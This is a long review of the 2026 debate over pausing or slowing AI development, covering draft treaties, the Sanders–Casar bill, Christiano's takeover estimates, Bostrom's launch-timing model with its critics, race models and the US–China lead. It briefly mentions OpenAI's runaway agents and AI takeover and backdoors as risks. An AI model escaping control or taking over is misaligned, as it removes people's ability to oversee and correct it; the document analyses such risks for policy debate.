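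Scher and colleagues give three reasons not to wait until the danger is closer before stopping. Developers cannot tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, so they may stop too late. Once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it, which requires far more intrusive inspections than controlling training. And with every year of delay, more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret data centres. These are strong reasons to prepare the controls early, but a weaker case for stopping at the level AI had reached in 2025, because they do not show how close that level was to the danger.

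Another alternative is a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do this work may not be good enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need to know that the systems were trustworthy, which is part of the problem the systems are supposed to solve.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft agreement, the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and a government could abuse its new surveillance powers. They think the risk of such abuse is smaller than the present risk that perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement, so they suggest starting with openness between countries and smaller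 steps that build trust.

### The calls of autumn 2026

US Senator Bernie Sanders, citing OpenAI's runaway agents, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. On 23 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to impose both. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban on superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a ban in every other country.

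One weakness of the bill is that its pause would end once officials had written their rules, even if no one had learned how to make AI safe. Another is that its ban would continue until Congress changed the law, even if everyone agreed that the problem was solved. The ban also covers any AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which might include systems that most researchers would not call superintelligent. Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

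Sanders had quoted a description of the agents by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disagreed with Sanders's conclusion. Patel thought that pausing immediately would make an AI takeover more likely and asked, "Pause to do what?" Two months later, a guest on Patel's podcast gave one of the clearest answers.

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him, but he was speaking as a private citizen. In the interview, published on 16 November as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence, which Patel's summary describes as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, would arrive within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than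 to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also gave a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That figure is higher partly because it is not limited to the next year.

Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress, meaning the search for better ways to build and train models. The main reason is security. A company might create a superintelligence, see that it is behaving dangerously and decide to hold it back. But if a rival country can steal the weights or the methods, holding it back achieves little, and fear of theft may push the company to carry on. In effect, the company takes the irreversible step before launch, when it creates a system it cannot guard, so security needs to improve before then.

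Accounts of the interview differ on what would end this pause. In Patel's summary, it lasts until the companies have secured their weights and research secrets, and Häggström (2026) describes it the same way in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. Mowshowitz adds that alignment must be ready too. The difference is large because companies broadly know how to improve their security and could estimate how long it would take, but nobody can say when alignment will be ready. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the companies hope AI systems will find a solution during the rapid progress itself.

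Two days after the interview appeared, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. The companies would use the time to make those models more reliable, remove jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he had once preferred narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state".

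Other researchers suggest ways to begin without waiting for a treaty. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company stop its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities. The company would move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume the runs and experiments if other companies did not follow. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

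A halt can also come later. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, that would let AI reach the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and then halt development. The halt could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but probably not in time on the present course.

### How much of the argument a person has to accept

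People who reject some of the four premises can still support a slowdown. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to turn against people may still worry about cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Someone who expects most failures to be repairable may want enough time between models to find and repair them. If good safety tests exist but take months to run, developers need time to run them. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that he believes AI can be built safely and would stop if he came to think otherwise.

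The case for a slowdown depends most on the premise that understanding of AI lags behind its capabilities. If safety research already kept pace, slower progress would make AI little safer, though it could still give workers and governments time to adapt. An indefinite halt is harder to justify than a slowdown, because going ahead in careful steps would make more sense if the launch risk were tiny, people could correct their mistakes, or good tests were available.

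How likely a person thinks disaster is also affects how long a halt they should accept. Suppose that research would eventually remove the launch risk completely, but that each year of waiting carries a background risk of an equally bad disaster. If *r* is the launch risk today and *b* is the background risk per year, waiting *n* years is better than launching now as long as

(1 − *b*)ⁿ > 1 − *r*

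| Launch risk today | Longest worthwhile wait if the background risk is 1% a year | If it is 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 years | about 105 years |
| 50% | about 69 years | about 690 years |
| 95% | about 298 years | about 3,000 years |

People who expect almost certain doom can therefore support a halt of almost any length without knowing much about the background risk. People who put the launch risk at 10% have a good reason not to launch today, but a halt of several decades makes sense for them only if other dangers are small and the research works well. Grace thinks the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little. In the table, that is clearly true when the launch risk is 95%, but at 10% it depends on the background risk.

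The two groups also disagree about small improvements in safety. Cutting the launch risk from 10% to 5% would save as many lives, on average, as cutting it from 95% to 90%, but launching at 90% would still be a terrible choice. A pause that ends on a fixed date after a modest gain in safety might therefore appeal to someone who starts from 10%, but it is no use to someone who starts out nearly certain of disaster.

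They also differ over what to do if a rival refuses to stop. Someone who thinks any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone sees no reason ever to resume, because winning the race would be no better than losing it. Someone who puts the risk at 20% for a careful developer and 40% for a careless one would want the careful one to finish first. Lifland's plan to resume development if China will not agree makes sense only on the second view.

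## The case that delay costs lives that could be saved

About 170,000 people die every day. Over six months, the length of the pause requested in the 2023 open letter, that comes to about 31 million deaths. If a well-aligned superintelligence could have prevented most of them, and the pause delayed its arrival by six months, the pause would have led to tens of millions of avoidable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models this argument mathematically and concludes that people alive today may have good reason to accept a large risk from launching it.

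Some opponents of the AI companies compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because it suggests that people who refuse to play are safe. He prefers to compare it to surgery on a heart patient who has perhaps months to live without the operation and many years if it succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in their book's title that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one "could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

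The best time to operate depends on how fast the disease is progressing, how quickly surgeons are improving, how much better the patient's life would be afterwards, and how the patient feels about risk. Bostrom's model has a term for each. It takes the person-affecting view. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, for later work.

### Launching now or never

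The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. If nobody launches it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If a launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's yearly death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

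With a launch risk of *p*, launching gives an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever *p* is below about 97%. The general rule is to launch if

launch risk < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. A constant death rate of 1/40 a year means 40 more years of life on average, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400.

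| Life after a successful launch | Cut-off if 1,400 years remain | Cut-off if 60 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The last column covers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing turns out to be very hard to stop. Even then, a 30% launch risk would be worth taking if the only alternative were never to launch. Bostrom adds that the acceptable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than these figures, because such a system might not kill everyone.

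The 97% figure has attracted the most attention, but few people propose never building superintelligence. Even Yudkowsky and Soares want to wait until the science has changed. It is more useful to compare launching today with launching later, when the risk may be lower.

### How long to wait

Suppose the launch risk today is *p*, and consider waiting one more year. Waiting has a cost because some people will die before the launch, at a rate of m₀. Their deaths deprive them of a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m₀(1 − *p*). Against this, people who wait still get to live the year. A year is 1/1,400 of a long life, which is m₁, so this part of the cost comes back. The benefit of waiting is the fall in the launch risk. People alive today should therefore wait as long as

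yearly fall in launch risk > m₀(1 − *p*) − m₁

This is the same rule as for the dam, with ordinary death replacing the flood. At a launch risk of 20%, the right-hand side is 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or about 1.9 percentage points a year. At a risk of 50%, it falls to about 1.2 points, because someone who dies before the launch loses less if the launch was more likely to kill them anyway.

Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. The risk then shrinks continuously at the rate r = −ln(1 − *g*), which is slightly more than *g*. If p₀ is the risk today, the best wait is

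t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Three cases show how the formula behaves:

| Launch risk today | Yearly fall, as a share of the remaining risk | Best wait | Launch risk at the end of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 3.2 years | 6.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |

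In the first case, the risk initially falls by about 2.1 points a year, just above the 1.9 points needed to justify waiting. The fall then slows while the reduction needed to justify waiting rises, and after eight months they are equal. The third case ends at the same launch risk as the first because the best stopping point depends on how fast research is going, not on the initial risk. For the same reason, someone who repeats the calculation every year will keep getting the same launch date rather than postponing it forever.

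One might expect slow research to call for the longest waits. In fact, both very slow and very fast research favour an early launch. For a launch risk that starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best wait | Launch risk at the end of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
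| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 12 months | 0.5% |

When research removes 1% of the risk each year, a year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but the delay does more than a point of harm, so there is no reason to wait. When research removes 90% each year, less than two years of waiting makes the remaining risk so small that further research can do little more. The longest justified wait, a little over nine and a half years, comes when research removes 7% or 8% of the risk each year.

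The formula assumes steady progress. As at the dam, it can therefore give bad advice if the benefits of research come late.

### What the answer depends on

The exact length of the 1,400-year life matters little, though it looks like the most speculative number in the model and some readers called it arbitrary. Once lives after launch are very long, making them longer hardly affects the timing. If people lived for a million years after a successful launch, the best wait in the first case would be five months rather than eight. The timing depends much more on whether superintelligence would stop ageing at all. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait in the same case would be almost 11 years. The argument for speed is therefore much weaker for someone who expects superintelligence to bring better medicine but no cure for ageing.

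The death rate before launch matters even more, and the model sets it too high for short waits. At the model's rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the actual number. The model gets the average of 40 remaining years right, but it assumes that a child and an 80-year-old have the same chance of dying this year. Most of today's population will die several decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short wait than the model implies. At the actual rate of about 0.75% a year, the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years in the first case, instead of eight months. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it is still several years. Other catastrophes would have to add about 1.75 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of death to bring the rate up to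 2.5%.

Medicine could also reduce the death rate without superintelligence. If it cut m₀ to a tenth of Bostrom's figure, the best wait in the first case would rise to nearly 24 years. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify much longer waits, perhaps 50 years, and that people could start waiting as soon as they saw it coming. Critics objected that he modelled the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That possibility favours a late pause, after AI has begun to help with medicine.

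### Discounting, better lives and a dislike of gambling

The basic model counts a year of life in the year 3000 the same as a year of life now. Most people do not see them as equal, and they may also care about how good their lives are and how much they have to gamble. Bostrom adds these factors one at a time. The waits below are his and are for a launch risk that falls by 10% a year. The cut-offs in the second column follow from his formulas and apply when the only alternative is never to launch.

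| Assumptions | Cut-off for launching now rather than never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also discount future years by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also make life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Also add a dislike of gambling | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years lowers the acceptable risk of death because it reduces the gain from launching. At 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 years at today's value, while the ordinary 40-year life is worth about 18. A successful launch would therefore less than double the value of a life, and the highest acceptable chance of death falls from 97% to 44%.

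A better life after launch favours launching sooner, because each year of delay is a year in worse conditions. A higher discount rate can then shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life soon. If life after launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. But a better future also means more to lose if the launch goes wrong, so beyond a certain point, improving it further no longer favours launching sooner. With a 3% discount rate and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

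Few people would flip a coin to decide between dying now and doubling the rest of their life. Bostrom represents this reluctance with relative risk aversion, the measure that Epstein used for savings. Based on health research, he sets it at 0.26, which is a mild dislike of gambling. Without discounting, a person with 40 years left and a risk aversion of 0.26 would accept the coin flip if winning meant living at least about 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse. At 0.35, the highest value Bostrom tries, winning would have to mean about 116 more years.

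With all three changes, the waits are still fairly short and the launches still dangerous. Starting from a launch risk of 50%, people would wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. Starting from 20%, they would launch once the risk had fallen to 17.9%. In a longer version of the model, which separates building from release, the best plan is to build quickly and then pause briefly before release.

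### Priority for the worse off

People can differ widely from the average in when they should want a launch. In the basic model, if the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. A person who is poor or in pain also has less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

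Many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are badly off, a position philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. The argument also covers people in poor countries. By his account, they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their shorter lives outweigh the youth of their populations.

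The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and extra years add little. This view would justify much longer waits, because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with age, problems that superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

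This is a good reply to the claim that old people do not value more life. But the case for giving priority to the worse off also assumes that the benefits would reach them. Suppose only one person in ten received the new treatments. The average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, so launching would beat never launching at any risk below 77%. Yet the other nine would face the full launch risk without gaining any extra years. Some critics also feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. The model leaves this danger out because it has no outcome worse than death.

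### Future generations

The most common objection is that the model leaves out everyone who has not been born. Bostrom had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely. In the 2026 model, extinction is bad only because it kills the people alive at the time. By the same reasoning, any earlier generation with a fair chance of curing ageing should have risked human extinction for the cure, even though nobody alive today would have been born if it had failed.

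Bostrom replied that he did not consider the person-affecting view correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a sensible moral outlook, like one party in a parliament, so it is worth finding out what it implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations large debts. Critics answered that governments do plan for climate change and nuclear waste many decades ahead. They also said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether any exist.

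Even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference to how long it is best to wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting ten years instead of eight months would cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to 7%. It would also reduce the average remaining life of people alive today by 9%, from about 1,121 years to 1,023. People who would give up a tenth of a very long life to make human extinction much less likely should therefore wait about ten years, even on the model's high estimate of the death rate.

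*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found a similar gap between private and shared interests. Binder weighed the risk of launching AGI against other threats to humanity and was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be worth taking for humanity as a whole. But selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept even more risk. Binder therefore warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger to humanity, since a selfish developer may be more willing to launch a safer system.

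Some readers went further than Bostrom in defending the interests of the living. They argued that possible future people are so numerous that counting them all would make the eight billion people alive now hardly matter, and that no decent morality could have this result. They also denied that a person-affecting view is selfish, since it counts every living stranger as much as oneself. They thought a government that blocked a cure by force would harm patients just as surely as a gunman who stopped a surgeon from operating. Opponents replied that failing to provide a cure is different from causing a disease, and that a developer who risks everyone's life is more like a factory that releases a poison. One defender admitted that the case for speeding up depended largely on the launch risk being low, which is a much narrower position than the 97% cut-off suggests.

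### Whether a 97% risk could ever be acceptable

One of the sharpest objections starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom notes that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The simplest model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. In both cases the average person gets 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have without a launch. But almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and that plan is arguably better than the gamble, since it would leave some people to carry on.

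Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later versions add considerations that the simple one leaves out. He also suggested that deliberately killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. Another difference is that the plan would leave the survivors far better off than the dead, while the gamble would affect everyone alike.

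The reply answers the charge that the paper recommends a 97% risk, but the objection also applies to lower risks. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch after almost nine years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting 40 years would reduce that chance to about 6%. But at the model's death rate, nearly two-thirds of the people alive today would have died by then, so the average remaining life for everyone alive today would be about 507 years, compared with 774 under the earlier launch. Someone who considers only those averages should take the 32% gamble, but also wanting humanity to survive is a strong reason to refuse it.

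### Children, humanity's survival and consent

People want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They care about their children, and many want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom says that an old person with a young grandchild might prefer to wait longer than their own health would suggest, but that young people also have parents and grandparents they want to save, so he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. This may be true among people already alive, but grandchildren not yet born have no wish for haste to offset their grandparents' wish for caution. When critics raised the survival of humanity, Bostrom agreed that people care about it but said it belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put aside.

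In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to that choice of priorities. He has learned much from Bostrom's earlier work on the risk of extinction, and was shocked to see him argue mostly for speed. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which would let him promote the bold claim that the world should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions. Häggström adds that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves until later, especially if the chance to publish later may never come.

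Bostrom admitted that people would probably quote the paper this way, and said the same had happened to much of his other work. The subtitle does limit the paper to existing people, and in the conclusion he repeats that limit and warns that the models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire. That is a fair defence of the calculations. The surgery analogy is more likely to mislead, because people can easily quote it without those limits, and because human extinction, unlike one patient's death, would prevent all future generations from existing.

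Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would recognise their own wishes in the model. If asked how large a risk of an AI catastrophe they would take in return for living to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, as he offers no survey, but it is still a serious objection because the model derives people's interests from their life expectancy rather than from what they say they want.

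Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, and a surgeon who operated anyway would commit a crime even if the odds of success were excellent. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion patients at once. Häggström accepts that requiring all of them to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

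Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that working out the odds of an operation does not take the decision away from the patient. In his view, people can study what would be best for those alive today without settling who should decide, and the real decision will probably not come from an ideal process anyway. This reasonably describes what the paper does, but it does not answer Häggström's demand, because a developer could accept every number in the model and still have no right to impose a one in five chance of death on people who had not agreed to it.

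Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who will die before a cure arrives. A world vote would give them a say, but they might well be outvoted, since most people have several decades left to live and so have more reason to wait.

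## The case that delay hands the lead to someone less careful

A vote, a law or a company's promise to wait binds only the people who accept it. If a rival keeps going, one developer's delay may change who launches first without preventing a launch. If the rival is less careful, like the second crew at the dam, the delay may make a catastrophe more likely. People who argue this way often agree that the launch risk is serious, which is why they want the most careful developer to stay ahead.

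### When being overtaken matters

Suppose a developer could launch today with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a year's wait would cut the risk to 6%. A rival is working on the same project by a method with a 30% risk. If the chance that the rival launches during that year is *q*, then the average risk from waiting is 6% × (1 − *q*) + 30% × *q*. This is less than 10% only if *q* is below one in six. In general, when the rival's risk is higher than the developer's would be after waiting, waiting helps if

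chance of being overtaken < (own risk today − own risk after waiting) / (rival's risk − own risk after waiting)

| Rival's launch risk | Waiting helps if the chance of being overtaken is below (a year cuts own risk from 10% to 6%) | The same, if a year cuts it to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 44% | 62% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% |
| 30% | 17% | 29% |
| 60% | 7% | 14% |

If the rival is as careful as the developer is today, waiting helps unless the rival is certain to launch first, because the worst that can happen is a launch at the same 10% risk. The argument against delay therefore depends on how much less careful the rival is. Evidence that a rival is close behind is not enough, since a fast rival may also be careful, especially if the leader publishes its safety methods.

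The calculation also assumes that the first successful launch ends the race, perhaps because a well-aligned superintelligence could protect the world against a dangerous one. If the rival would still launch next year, with its 30% risk, launching today would give the world a 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% chance of surviving both launches. Waiting would raise this to 0.94 × 0.7 = 65.8%. Anyone who wants to hurry to win should therefore explain how winning would prevent later launches.

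The rival's behaviour may also depend on what the leader does. A rival racing out of fear might slow down if the leader did, but one who sees the delay as a chance to win might take more risks.

### How a race wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition changes how much care developers take. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

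A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

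s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Once teams are cutting corners, doubling their number halves the level of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

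| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more knowledge all make a disaster more likely here. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than speed. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

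Secrecy does not necessarily make races safe. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can hinder the trust that agreements need, and countries must reveal something about their work to verify an agreement.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 60%. If a pause let the second team halve the gap, the leader's safety would fall to 30%. This is a good argument for having a lead, but in the model a lead makes the world safer only because the leader trades it for safety. A leader that used its lead to get further ahead would be no safer.

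The model starts after everyone has decided to race, so nobody in it can pause, negotiate or learn. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a race in which teams face both careful and careless rivals. Careless teams work faster but may lose the prize because of a setback, and teams gradually copy whichever approach has done better.

Suppose the race is short and carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If every team were careless, prizes would arrive 1.5 times as often, so the teams would be better off all being careful only if the chance of a setback were above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. But carelessness spreads unless that chance is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. The 3 appears because a careless team beats careful rivals and ties with careless ones, while a careful team ties with careful rivals and loses to careless ones. When half the teams are careless,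 they therefore win three times as large a share of the prizes as the careful teams do, before counting the extra speed and the setbacks.

When the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, the teams end up worse off because each does what seems best for itself, and a rule that made them all careful would help everyone. Below 33%, such a rule would do harm. These thresholds apply to setbacks that cost a team its prize. If a disaster could kill everyone, caution would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

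Enmity toward the rival also changes the overtaking example. Suppose the rival is exactly as careful as the developer, with a 10% risk, but the developer considers the rival's success only half as good as its own. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 8%. If the developer considers the rival's success as bad as a catastrophe, the chance must be below about 4%. A developer can therefore have a strong reason to race a careful rival, but that reason is about who will hold power after a successful launch, and the race still makes everyone less safe.

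### How far ahead the United States is

Worries about power are prominent in the arguments about China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a 2026 essay about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

The size of that lead determines how long democracies could pause without losing it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore considers Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is about 23% of a 6-month lead over China, or 12% of a 12-month lead.

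Other estimates are similar. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, though he warned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead. Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Axios' *AI+ Government* cites a US Commerce Department analysis that found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind.

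If these figures are right, the United States could pause for three months and probably stay ahead, but if it paused alone for a year, the pause would be longer than its lead. China might still take more than eight months to catch up. Chinese developers can learn from American models, partly by training their own models on those models' answers, a method called distillation. If American progress stopped, they would have to make more of the next discoveries themselves.

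They would also have to do it with less computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which China would need years to match. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. This might make the US company's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because not all of the work can happen in parallel. Even after giving up some of its lead to improve safety, the company could keep pace with its rival using only part of its computing power.

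Computing power also determines how many AI systems a country can run. Parrack calculates that if China spent half of its computing power on research and each leading US company matched that effort, the United States would still have about 17 times as much as China left for running AI systems. Those systems could do useful work or defend against attacks. Slowing down might not lose much time, because accidents cause delays too. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

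This is a good reason to think the United States could slow down for a while without falling behind, but it assumes that the advantage in computing power would last. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls on AI chips failed. Theft of a model's weights, which Christiano fears, could also eliminate the research lead. Parrack argues that slowing down would give US companies time to improve their security.

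*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, which is one reason he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

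Ordinary safety rules would use up very little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that such rules would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. With a tenfold advantage in computing power, American companies could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. This estimate weakens the objection that safety rules would help China catch up, but it does not support a long halt, which would use up far more of the lead.

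Some critics question whether a small lead matters so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

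### Jensen Huang's dissent

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most leading AI companies use. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, and Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang also told CBS News that the United States must move "as fast as we can", though Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he did not think speed should mean releasing unsafe products.

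Huang also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that Huang had said only weeks earlier that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that a company that felt out of control should slow down while the others carried on.

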